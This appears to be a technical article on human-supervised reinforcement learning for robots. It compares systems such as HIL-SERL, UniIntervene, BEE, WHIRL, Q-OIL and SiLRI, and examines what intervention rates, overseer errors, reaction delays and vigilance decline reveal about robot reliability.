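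Takeovers can also mislead the robot. If the operator keeps rescuing bad attempts and finishing the task, the robot overestimates its chance of succeeding alone from the states just before each rescue. Luo and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable, especially early on. They found that the robot learns faster if the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore.

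### What HIL-SERL achieved

The robots learned twelve policies. Besides inserting the memory card, they learned to thread a timing belt over pulleys with two arms and to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. The timing belt took 6 hours of training, and the other policies took between 1 and 2.5 hours each. Every policy then succeeded in all 100 test trials without help. The robots also assembled a whole IKEA shelf by chaining three policies, succeeding in 10 out of 10 trials with up to two attempts at each stage.

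Imitation alone worked much less well with similar human help. For ten of the policies, Luo and colleagues trained a comparison policy with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. For the other two, where takeovers were impractical, they trained the comparison policy to imitate 50 or 200 demonstrations. The imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, and only 2% of the time with the timing belt.

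More demonstrations could not always replace takeovers either. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the reinforcement learner succeeded 100% of the time at flipping an object in a pan, but 48% of the time with the memory card and never with the dashboard.

The share of steps under human control, averaged over 20 episodes, fell to zero during training. But the operators deliberately helped often at first and less as the robot improved, so the decline partly reflects how they chose to help. Tests without human help show that the final policies worked, but nobody knows how much earlier the operators could have stopped.

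This share also leaves out the time between attempts. The twelve runs add up to 438,000 steps, or 12.2 hours at ten steps a second, but training took 23.75 hours. The remaining time included resets, pauses and computation. In the Jenga task, the operator never took over, because a person can't usefully correct a whip in mid-stroke. Someone still had to judge the result of each attempt and reset the tower. At 20 steps per attempt, the 10,000 steps required 500 judgements in 75 minutes, none of which counts as a takeover.

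### A program that notices stalled progress

Deng, Gao and colleagues argue in *UniIntervene* (2026) that most of the human effort in this kind of training goes to robots that make no progress rather than robots that are about to break something. Their program, also called UniIntervene, is meant to detect the lack of progress before the operator does.

It relies on a neural network trained beforehand on recorded successes and failures. The network estimates the robot's progress as a value $V$ between zero (the start) and one (success). The program adds up the shortfall in progress over the last eight steps:

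$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^{\,i}\left(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\right)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in progress during one step. The robot should gain at least 0.005 per step, which would complete the task in 200 steps. $R$ rises when the robot progresses more slowly than this and falls when it progresses faster, with recent steps counting most. The program intervenes when its estimate of $R$ reaches zero.

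If the robot has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, $R$ is about 0.02 and the program intervenes. If the robot gained 0.01 in each of seven steps and then lost 0.01, $R$ is still slightly negative, so the program lets it continue. Robots need this leeway because they often have to back off briefly, for example to get a better grip.

Once the program steps in, it searches a memory of 120 or 240 past episodes in which progress recovered, and picks the one that started most like the present situation. A second policy then makes eight movements towards the state the robot reached in that episode. The operator can still take over if this fails.

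Deng and colleagues tested the program on five tasks with one robot arm: picking out an eggplant from other objects, inserting a flexible tube, inserting a memory card, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Over three training runs, the operator controlled 34.3% of the steps with HIL-SERL alone and 14.6% with UniIntervene added, a 57% reduction. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, which the paper's headline reports as a relative gain of 8.6%.

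Success was measured over 20 episodes per task, so the gain amounts to seven more successes in 100 episodes, or one or two per task, which could be chance. The evidence for the reduction in human control is stronger, because it fell by roughly half to two thirds on every task. The 57% refers to steps, so it doesn't show whether takeovers became rarer or shorter.

It also leaves out the help that went into preparing the program. For example, the memory for the memory-card task came from 40,742 candidate segments of earlier runs. Any human corrections in those runs were part of the effort it took to need fewer later.

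### What UniIntervene++ hands over

Before training starts, UniIntervene learns when to step in, and its rule stays fixed while the robot improves. In *UniIntervene++*, a later system from the same laboratory, a scheduler keeps learning throughout training. It decides when to help, what kind of help to give, and when to return control. The human operator can still override the system for safety.

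The scheduler chooses among three controllers. The first is the robot's current policy. The second steers the arm back to a point on a successful demonstration. The third follows a plan of movements and gripper commands for the task, using estimates of where the objects are. The scheduler learns from the reward that follows each choice, minus a penalty for using the second or third controller.

A scheduler like this might keep choosing a reliable helper even after the robot no longer needs it. UniIntervene++ therefore reserves periods in which the robot must work alone. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far, or if it completes the task. After several passes in a row, the periods get longer.

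The main results are averages over five tasks, three of which also appear in the earlier paper:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

Each success rate covers 300 test episodes, so UniIntervene++ succeeded 269 times and each of the others 251 times.

With UniIntervene++, a person or a program was helping during 56.04% of the steps, slightly more than the human share with HIL-SERL, so the robot did not need less help overall. Programs provided nearly all of that help in place of people. In tests on two of the tasks, success fell to zero without the controller that follows a plan, because the robot hardly ever succeeded by itself and had almost no rewards to learn from. The intervention rate doesn't include the effort of preparing these plans.

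The robot received less help as it learned. In the ring-transfer task, the policy's success rate when acting alone rose from zero to 88.33%, and its share of control rose from 36% to 91%. This run took 131 minutes of robot time, the longest of the five, and a person controlled 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. Monitoring may have taken hundreds of times longer than that.

### Getting more from each correction

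Two other recent systems are designed to learn more from the operator's takeovers. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pretrained model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. During training, the operator corrects the actions the robot is about to take. BEE learns to predict the average correction and how much corrections vary for each part of the action, such as the angle of one joint.

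The new policy must then stay close to what the operator would do, but only where the operator is consistent. BEE limits the quantity

$$\rho=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j-h_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $a_j$ is part $j$ of the policy's action, $h_j$ is the predicted human choice, $\sigma_j$ is the predicted spread of corrections and $D$ is the number of parts. In a task where the robot plugs in a phone charger, the spread differed about threefold between joints. The same deviation therefore counts about nine times as much for the most consistently corrected joint as for the least, where the robot has more freedom to improve on the operator.

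Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 90 episodes on each of three real tasks and 45 on a fourth, which was a simulation. For BEE, about 20 of these were episodes of human corrections recorded in advance. The results come from 60 test trials per task:

| Task | Success before | Success with BEE | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
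| Hanging up a snack package | 0.0% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 90.0% | 27.4% |

The budget was small only because the starting model had already received most of its teaching, from 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task. The real tasks take 30 to 60 seconds, so if the demonstrations took as long, they would total 1.7 to 15 hours for each task. At the same pace, the 70 live episodes of hanging up a snack package would take 35 to 70 minutes. HIL-SERL, which did not start from the pretrained model, never succeeded at this task or the simulated one within the budget, even though the operator controlled more than 90% of the steps. The same happened with SiLRI, a method designed for unreliable human corrections.

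In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat takeovers as warnings. Their system, WHIRL, trains a robot hand with 16 joints. The operator wears a glove to control the fingers, steers the arm with a SpaceMouse and presses a foot pedal to take over. A policy trained on 15 to 30 demonstrations stays fixed, while reinforcement learning adds small adjustments to its actions.

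WHIRL's world model predicts the next state, the reward, whether the episode will end, and the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step. The policy receives a penalty proportional to that probability, so it learns to avoid situations that make the operator step in. The penalty doesn't enter the estimates of future reward, because the operator's habits are not part of the task and a nervous operator could make a good approach to an object seem to have little value.

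In tests with the pedal switched off, the hand trained with WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 trials across five tasks. A version with takeovers but no world model succeeded in 93, and reinforcement learning with neither succeeded in 95. Takeovers therefore showed a benefit only when WHIRL used them to predict risk.

The paper's largest reduction in human control, 84%, was in pulling open a drawer. At the end of training, the operator controlled 11.3% of the steps without the world model and 1.8% with it. Each figure covers only the final five episodes, which run for at most 22.5 seconds each, so the operator was in control for up to 13 seconds in total without the world model and up to 2 seconds with it. On the three object-pickup tasks, both versions eventually needed no takeovers, but WHIRL reached that point sooner.

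### Why the rate falls

The five systems differ too much in preparation and measurements to be ranked. The table shows how each was prepared and what the operator still had to do.

| System | Tasks | Prior training per task | Human-controlled share | Time per task | Success after training | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 12 assembly and handling policies | 20–30 demonstrations | Fell to 0%, no total given | 1–2.5 hours, timing belt 6 | 100% of 100 trials each | Not stated |
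| UniIntervene | 5 on one arm | 20 demonstrations and earlier runs | 14.6% | Not stated | 88% of 100 trials in all | Not stated |
| UniIntervene++ | 5 on one arm | Demonstrations and task plans | 0.77% | 29–131 minutes of robot steps | 89.67% of 300 trials in all | Not stated |
| BEE | 3 real tasks | 200–900 demonstrations, 20 corrected episodes | 12.2%, 17.0% and 65.3% | 70 live episodes, hours not stated | 100%, 85% and 90% of 60 trials each | Apparently one |
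| WHIRL | 5 with a robot hand | 15–30 demonstrations | 1.8% at the end of the drawer task | About 7 minutes of robot steps, 42 for the longest task | 94% of 130 trials in all | One |

A falling share is hard to interpret even within one study. Suppose the robot spends a fraction $d$ of its own steps in difficult situations and makes an error at a fraction $e$ of those steps. The operator reacts to a fraction $h$ of the errors, and each takeover lasts $L$ steps. For every step the robot controls, the person then controls an average of $x=d\,e\,h\,L$ steps, and the human share is

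$$\frac{x}{1+x}$$

If 10% of situations are difficult, the robot errs in 10% of those, the operator reacts to 80% of the errors, and each takeover lasts 10 steps, the share is 7.4%. Halving any one of these four numbers lowers it to 3.8%, but only a lower $e$ means the robot handles difficult situations better.

**The operator may have changed.** A person who has watched a robot recover from many awkward positions may wait longer before stepping in, which lowers $h$. The rate can also vary widely between studies of the same method. HIL-SERL averaged 37% human control on inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel in the June paper on UniIntervene, and 60% on those tasks in the October paper on UniIntervene++. Both papers come from the same laboratory and use the same model of robot arm, but the operators, task details or length of training may have differed. The October paper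 also reports the same rates for UniIntervene as the June paper on the tube and the whiteboard, 15.8% and 10.9%. If those figures came from the earlier runs, the October paper's comparison mixes old and new conditions.

To keep the operator's behaviour constant, Yin and colleagues had one person supervise every run and take over only if the hand was about to leave its workspace or if it was losing or had dropped the object. But the operator knew which method was running, which could have affected borderline decisions to take over. They also warn that the world model learns this person's threshold for taking over and may need recalibration for a more or less cautious operator.

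**The situations may have become easier.** Luo and colleagues saw the robot's movements narrow into a funnel around the successful paths as it learned to insert the memory card. The robot got better at the task, but it also met fewer unusual situations. The card's starting position varied by only 4 cm, and a larger shift might bring the takeovers back. A helper like UniIntervene can lower $d$ directly by moving the robot out of trouble before the person reacts. WHIRL trains the policy to avoid takeovers, so the intervention rate is partly its training target. A policy could meet that target by never approaching a difficult object, much as the simulated car with a fixed takeover penalty learned to stand still.

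A policy can be poor even when the intervention rate is low. In the phone-charging task, an imitation learner based on DAgger needed only 7.8% human control, compared with BEE's 12.2%, though Zhao and colleagues caution that the two rates aren't directly comparable. The DAgger learner succeeded 63.3% of the time, down from 90% for the model it started from. In the June experiments with UniIntervene, another automatic helper reduced HIL-SERL's human share from 34.3% to 24.6%, but success fell from 81% to 77%.

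Testing the robot without help, from the same range of starting positions each time, gives much better evidence of learning than the takeover curve, because the result doesn't depend on how readily the operator steps in. The test doesn't show how the robot would cope with situations outside that range.

### Failures that a reset can undo

Most errors in these experiments take a few seconds to undo. The robot misses a slot, drops a package or folds a towel badly, and a person or a scripted movement puts everything back. Luo and colleagues left the memory card unlatched after each insertion so that it was easier to remove. None of the tasks has a trap in the theorists' sense, because the robot can always start another episode.

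The researchers had also removed much of the danger before training began. In most HIL-SERL tasks, the arm's controller works like a spring that pulls the arm towards a target position, so the force grows with the distance to the target. The controller caps that distance, and therefore the force, at each of its 1,000 updates per second. The cap protects the parts during random exploration, but no intervention rate includes this protection.

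The low intervention rates also depend on letting the robot fail. A robot trained with HIL-SERL learns from failed attempts that earn no reward, and the operator corrects only some of its errors. If a failed insertion destroyed the robot, the operator would have to step in whenever failure seemed possible, including many times when the robot would have succeeded. Interventions would make up a larger share of training, and the robot would lose the failures it learns from.

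One hundred trials are too few to rule out rare failures, even if every trial succeeds. After 100 successes in 100 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a warehouse robot that delivers 400 bins a day would fail about 12 times a day. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fails, the robot would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 4.8 seconds per insertion, that would take 40 hours, not counting the resets.

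## What overseers get wrong and how it changes the count

A takeover counts as one intervention whether the operator improves the situation or makes it worse. Overseers make several kinds of error, and each affects the number of interventions differently.

| Error | Warehouse example | What happens if the robot asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The overseer means "leave it" but presses "lift" | The next answer is probably right |
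| Persistent misjudgement | The overseer thinks a full drum is empty | The overseer gives the same wrong answer |
| Late reaction | The overseer brakes after the robot has hit a shelf | There was no time to ask |
| Missed danger | The overseer doesn't notice someone behind a pallet | The robot has no reason to ask, because nobody has noticed a problem |

### Repeated answers

Suppose the overseer answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability $\eta$, which is below one half, and each slip is independent of the others. The robot asks $n$ times and follows the majority. The majority can mislead it only if at least half the answers are wrong, although on average only a share $\eta$ of them should be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, bounds the probability of this by

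$$e^{-2n\left(\frac12-\eta\right)^2}$$

If the robot tolerates a wrong majority with probability $\delta$, it can set this expression equal to $\delta$ and solve for the number of answers:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\left(\frac12-\eta\right)^2}$$

For $\delta = 0.001$, this gives 22 answers if the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, 87 at 30% and 346 at 40%. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary; at 10%, for example, nine answers are enough. The overseer's margin here is $1-2\eta$, so the formula also explains why the query bound of Sekhari and colleagues grows with the inverse square of the margin.

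Extra reliability requires few additional answers, since making $\delta$ ten times smaller takes only seven more at a 10% error rate. The number grows much faster as the overseer becomes less reliable, quadrupling each time the distance between $\eta$ and one half is halved.

A robot that has to find a load limit among 1,024 candidates needs ten answers from a perfect overseer. If the overseer makes independent errors, the robot can repeat each question and take the majority answer. To get all ten right with a probability of 99.9%, it can allow each majority an error probability of 0.0001. That takes 29 answers per question, or 290 in total, if the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, and 4,610 in total if the overseer is wrong 40% of the time. Independent errors multiply the number of queries, but that number still grows logarithmically with the number of candidates.

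### Blind spots and emergencies

The formula fails if the answers share a cause of error. Suppose 2% of bins contain a liquid that nobody can see from outside, so every overseer calls them safe. With 22 answers per bin, the robot makes almost no errors on the other bins, but it still gets the 2% wrong. Asking 346 different people wouldn't help. It might even do harm, because 346 unanimous answers would leave the robot with no statistical reason to keep asking.

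Partly shared errors also limit how much the robot gains by asking more people. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of 0.1, the share of wrong answers varies at least as much as it would with ten independent answers, however many people the robot asks.

Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among distractors, suggest that observers share blind spots. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets. If two people missed targets independently at that rate, together they would miss only 16%. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together did not increase the number of rare targets they found.

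Correcting a persistent misjudgement takes a different kind of evidence, such as a scale, a second camera or the result of the action. In Road Runner, the researchers found the wrong labels because the agent died unexpectedly. When a mistake can't be undone, its result comes too late to prevent the harm, which is why Kosoy's mentor can be mediocre but must never enter a trap.

In an emergency, there may not be time for even one answer. At 0.8 seconds each, the speed measured in Pong, 22 answers take almost 18 seconds. A warehouse robot can often stop and wait that long, but a car drifting out of its lane can't. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane.

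### Noise when the learner chooses its questions

Wrong answers also affect active learners, which choose their own queries. Let $\nu$ be the error rate of the best rule in the class. It can be above zero because the overseer makes mistakes or because no rule in the class matches the overseer's judgement. The learner looks for a rule with an error rate of at most $\nu+\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ is the excess error it tolerates.

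Load limits without noise are a favourable case. A learner that always asks about a bin in the middle of the uncertain range needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ answers to reach an excess error of $\varepsilon$, which is 7 answers for 1% and 10 for 0.1%. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a passive learner, which can't choose its cases, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers. Ignoring constants, that is 100 for 1% and 1,000 for 0.1%.

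Noise can remove most of this advantage. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved that for any class with a finite VC dimension $d$ greater than one, some distribution of cases and answers forces every active learner to make a number of queries of order

$$\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to succeed at least half the time. The result applies when $\nu$ is at most 25% and at least twice $\varepsilon$. With $d=10$ and $\nu=10\%$, the expression is 1,000 for an excess error of 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%. Ten times the accuracy thus takes a hundred times as many answers, whereas the noise-free search for a load limit needed three more.

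The proof uses $d$ cases that the class can label in every possible way. One is common and has an obvious answer. The others are rare, and the overseer's answers to them are close to coin flips. If $\nu$ is 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the overseer gives the better answer to a rare case only 58% of the time, 8 points above chance. The learner has to find the better answer for about three quarters of the rare cases. As in the formula for repeated answers, the number of answers needed for each is proportional to the inverse square of that 8-point margin. The constant in the proof is very small, so in this example the proof only rules out success with about ten queries or fewer, and the bound is more useful for showing how the number of queries grows than for predicting it.

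The same bound implies that an agent can stop asking only if it accepts some fixed excess error. Beygelzimer and colleagues compare an active learner with one that sees the answers to all $T$ cases, whose excess error is about $\sqrt{d\nu/T}$. Substituting this error into the bound gives $\nu T$ queries. With 5% noise and a million bins, an active learner needs on the order of 50,000 answers to match that error, and its rate of asking settles near 5% instead of approaching zero.

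An upper bound in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) shows when noise starts to matter. Apart from a factor that depends on the distribution of cases, it is of order

$$d\,\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\varepsilon+d\ln^2\frac1\varepsilon$$

The first term disappears when there is no noise. For an excess error of 1%, it exceeds the second once the noise $\nu$ is above about 2%, and at 10% noise it is about 22 times as large. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) shows that for thresholds such as load limits, on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries are still enough if the tolerated excess error is at least comparable to the noise. A robot with a 5% noisy overseer can therefore reach roughly 5% excess error quickly, but further improvement may be slow.

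Choosing which questions to ask still reduces the number of labels needed. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the main term in the number of labels is always smaller than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to $\nu$. Practical savings can be more modest. Beygelzimer and colleagues' active learner used less than a third of the labels when learning to tell handwritten threes from fives, and a simpler version used 40% to 82% on five standard data sets. In most of these tests, the active learner made about as many errors as a learner given all the labels.

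### How good people's corrections are

The error rate is an input to these bounds. *Q-OIL* measured a closely related quantity for takeovers. Eight participants familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. Their 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. To judge the actions, the researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its estimates of future reward.

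By these estimates, people tended to take over after the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had worsened over several steps, and the robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. On held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of interventions, while a rule based on the quality of the current action identified 45%. But when the first rule predicted an intervention, it was right only 17.5% of the time, so much of people's timing remains unexplained.

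The corrections were often poor. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. After the average correction, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. One likely reason is that people who take over start from an awkward position they didn't create.

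If each correction were an independent vote on whether the human's action beats the robot's, between 30.1% and 48.2% of the votes would be wrong. By the formula for repeated answers, a majority vote would then need between 88 and about 10,700 corrections to be 99.9% reliable. Real takeovers don't provide that many independent votes on one situation, so a robot that copied every correction would learn many bad actions. But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to people, because the reference estimates can be wrong and a poor first move can be part of a good recovery.

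Some corrections were reasonable but didn't fit what the robot was learning. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

The method, also called Q-OIL, uses corrections as suggestions to explore. It gives the robot a small bonus reward $b$ for each step under human control. The obvious danger is that the robot will seek takeovers to collect the bonus, much as the simulated car drove towards the edge of the road when takeovers carried no penalty. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, networks that estimate future reward. The task critic learns from the real reward alone. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, learns the target

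$$r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the real reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $s'$ and $a'$ the next state and action. Because the estimate of the future comes from the task critic, the bonus makes the corrected action look better but adds nothing to the actions that led to the takeover. The policy also imitates the corrections slightly. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus affects a smaller share of the training data, so the robot can abandon suggestions that don't help it finish the task.

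The researchers compared Q-OIL with a method that combines reinforcement learning and imitation but has no bonus. Both started from the same kind of pretrained model for a two-armed robot:

| Task | Method | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Full task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | Without bonus | 36 | 25.2% | 0% of 30 trials |
| | Q-OIL | 17 | 18.1% | 50% of 30 trials |
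| Pouring coffee beans | Without bonus | Not stated | 23.8% | 30% of 10 trials |
| | Q-OIL | Not stated | 10.7% | 70% of 10 trials |

On the backpack task, the number of takeovers fell by 53% but the human-controlled share fell by only 28%, so the remaining takeovers were probably longer. The four extra successes in the coffee task could be due to chance. In simulations with a perfect overseer, most methods learned well and plain imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage appeared as the corrections got worse.

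### Following the human where they are consistent

In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) try to tell good corrections from poor ones by how much they vary. In one task, a robot hangs a decorative knot on a hook. People pick up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements differ widely when they put it over the hook. The method, SiLRI, keeps the robot close to the human's movements during the pickup and lets it find its own way to hang the knot.

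A network learns the human's average action $\beta(s)$ in each state and the spread $\sigma(s)$ around it. Another network sets a weight $\lambda(s)$, and the policy $\pi$ learns to minimize

$$\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2}{1+\lambda(s)}$$

where $Q$ estimates future reward. A large weight makes the robot imitate, while a weight near zero lets it pursue reward. The weight rises whenever the squared distance between the two actions exceeds $6\sigma(s)+0.1$ and falls when the distance is smaller. If the spread is 0.05, for example, the robot's action may differ from the human's by up to about 0.63, and if it is 0.2, by up to about 1.14. On a task in which the robot opened a cabinet, the average weight soon rose above 1 and later settled near 0.3, so imitation accounted for more than half of the objective at first and about a quarter later.

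SiLRI can discount an operator's random slips because they increase the spread of the operator's actions, but it can't distinguish a consistent mistake from skill. If an operator always grips a fragile box too hard, the spread is small and the method holds the robot to the same grip.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two types of robot arm, using 20 demonstrations and 40 to 65 minutes of training for each task. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, saving 18 minutes. The table shows success rates over 15 trials per condition. In the disturbed trials, the researchers moved the object while the robot was working.

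| Task | SiLRI | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI, disturbed | HIL-SERL, disturbed | HG-DAgger, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin lid | 100% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 33% | 7% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 67% | 27% | 53% | 47% | 20% | 27% |
| Hanging the knot | 100% | 0% | 53% | 53% | 0% | 27% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | 80% | 27% | 27% |

HIL-SERL did much worse here than in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, where it succeeded in every trial. The robots in the new tests had more space to explore, with objects up to 30 cm from their usual position and no limits on how the gripper could rotate.

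The knot task also shows that more help can hurt. HG-DAgger, which only imitates, improved fastest at first, but its success rate during training dropped to 40% as it received more poor corrections. On the block-pushing task, a skilled operator needed an average of 99 steps per episode and an unskilled one 125. After an hour of training, SiLRI averaged about 74% across the two operators, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied far more. This comparison uses only one training run per operator.

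Zhao and colleagues found that a robot could become too reliant on help if the operator corrected every small mistake. They therefore wrote a protocol for timing interventions:

1. The operator controls the robot throughout the first three to five episodes.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it explore until time runs out.
3. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier in the next episode, at the point where the error begins.
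4. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

Operators can't follow these rules strictly, but the rules make comparisons between methods fairer. They also make the intervention rate depend partly on the protocol. The second rule is suitable only where the robot can fail safely, since it requires the operator to watch a serious error without stopping it.

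### Late reactions

The best evidence on reaction times comes from drivers who take over from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one collection of 520 cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean is a poor guide to safety because a substantial minority of drivers take much longer. Times measured in simulators can also differ considerably from those in real cars.

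The delay continues after the overseer first responds. In the 540 takeovers analysed in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The longest time to regain control was 21.20 seconds.

In these studies the car usually signals when it needs help. If it fails without warning, the driver has to notice the problem first. Earlier laboratory studies found that drivers responded within one or two seconds when the failure was obvious and urgent. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) tested a wider range of failures by adding steering errors of different sizes in a simulator. Drivers responded more slowly and less consistently to mild errors, and doing a memory task at the same time also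 affected their responses. From these results, Mole and colleagues predict high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

An overseer can compensate for slow reactions by stepping in sooner, but this requires many more interventions. A warehouse robot moving at one metre per second covers 2.7 metres in the average takeover time. Suppose it comes within three metres of a person 50 times per shift and fails to stop once in every 1,000 approaches. An overseer who waits for a clear failure intervenes once in 20 shifts, probably too late. One who always stops the robot at three metres intervenes 1,000 times in the same period, 999 of them unnecessarily. Slowing the robot to 0.3 metres per second cuts the distance it covers during a takeover to 0.8 metres, so the overseer can wait longer before deciding, but the robot delivers fewer bins.

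### Rare dangers and declining vigilance

People also miss more dangers when dangers are rare. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), participants watched dots move towards an object on a screen and had to press a button if a dot failed to turn away. Half the relevant dots failed to turn in one condition, and only 6% did in the other. Each condition lasted about 30 minutes, in blocks of 110 seconds.

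In the first block, participants missed 29% of the frequent failures and 40% of the rare ones. With practice, misses of frequent failures fell to about 17%, but misses of rare ones rose to 76% by the final block. Responses to rare failures also became slower. These rates imply the following numbers for an average block late in the experiment:

| | Frequent failures | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|
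| Failures | 16 | 2 |
| Caught | 13.3 | 0.5 |
| Missed | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The rare condition had one eighth as many failures but more than half as many misses, so interventions were about 28 times rarer. If overseers of a learning robot behave the same way, the intervention count will exaggerate the robot's progress, because part of the decline will come from overseers missing failures. The exact ratios are uncertain, since each block had only two failures in the rare condition.

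People can miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The careful Pong agent attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations. If its overseer also missed 30% of catastrophes, collecting 120 examples would take 159 days of nonstop watching instead of 111. About 51 missed catastrophes would also enter the training data labeled "safe", and the blocker would learn to let similar actions through.

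Training doesn't seem to prevent this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. They say the main cause is that people who expect no target need more evidence before they report one. Telling people after each decision whether they were right can make this worse, because it reminds them how rare targets are. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most of these misses to wandering attention. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since shorter sessions might help people whose minds wander but wouldn't necessarily change how much evidence people require.

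Most of the decline in vigilance occurs in the first 15 minutes of a monitoring task, according to *Underload on the Road*. Many HIL-SERL runs lasted one to two and a half hours, though frequent takeovers early in training probably helped the operators stay alert. Vigilance also declines outside the laboratory. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports on a study of four production cars in which drivers' vigilance declined more under partial automation than when they drove themselves.

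Only one of the seven remedies for missed rare targets worked, which was to show occasional bursts of frequent targets and give feedback during them. The warehouse could imitate this by regularly staging dangers and telling the overseer which ones they missed. But the bursts also increased false alarms, so the overseer would probably stop the robot more often when it was doing nothing wrong.

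## How much supervised operation shows that the overseer can leave

The warehouse overseer can't stay alert indefinitely and will want to know when it is safe to stop watching. The overseer can't judge that from the number of corrections it took to teach the robot, because those corrections are enough only if the robot considered the true rule and the overseer's answers were right. If nobody is sure of that, someone has to watch the robot work without help. Supporting a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure, or 75 days at 400 bins a day.

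### The rule of three

Suppose the robot fails with the same probability $p$ on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The probability that the true rate is below this limit also depends on what was already known about the robot, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

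Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At 0.8 seconds per trial, the overseer's speed in Pong, that is 28 days of continuous watching, or 83 eight-hour shifts. If the agent never fails, these hours yield no examples of danger, unlike the hours spent collecting rare catastrophes to train a blocker. If it fails once, showing the same limit takes 4.7 million trials.

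When the overseer takes over, nobody sees what the robot would have done, so a cautious tester counts every takeover as a failure. Overseers also miss failures, especially rare ones. If they notice only half of them, a record with no observed failures has to be twice as long to support the same limit on the failure rate. Similar trips also provide less evidence than independent trials, as with 400 trips down one aisle on a quiet afternoon.

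### Miles without a death

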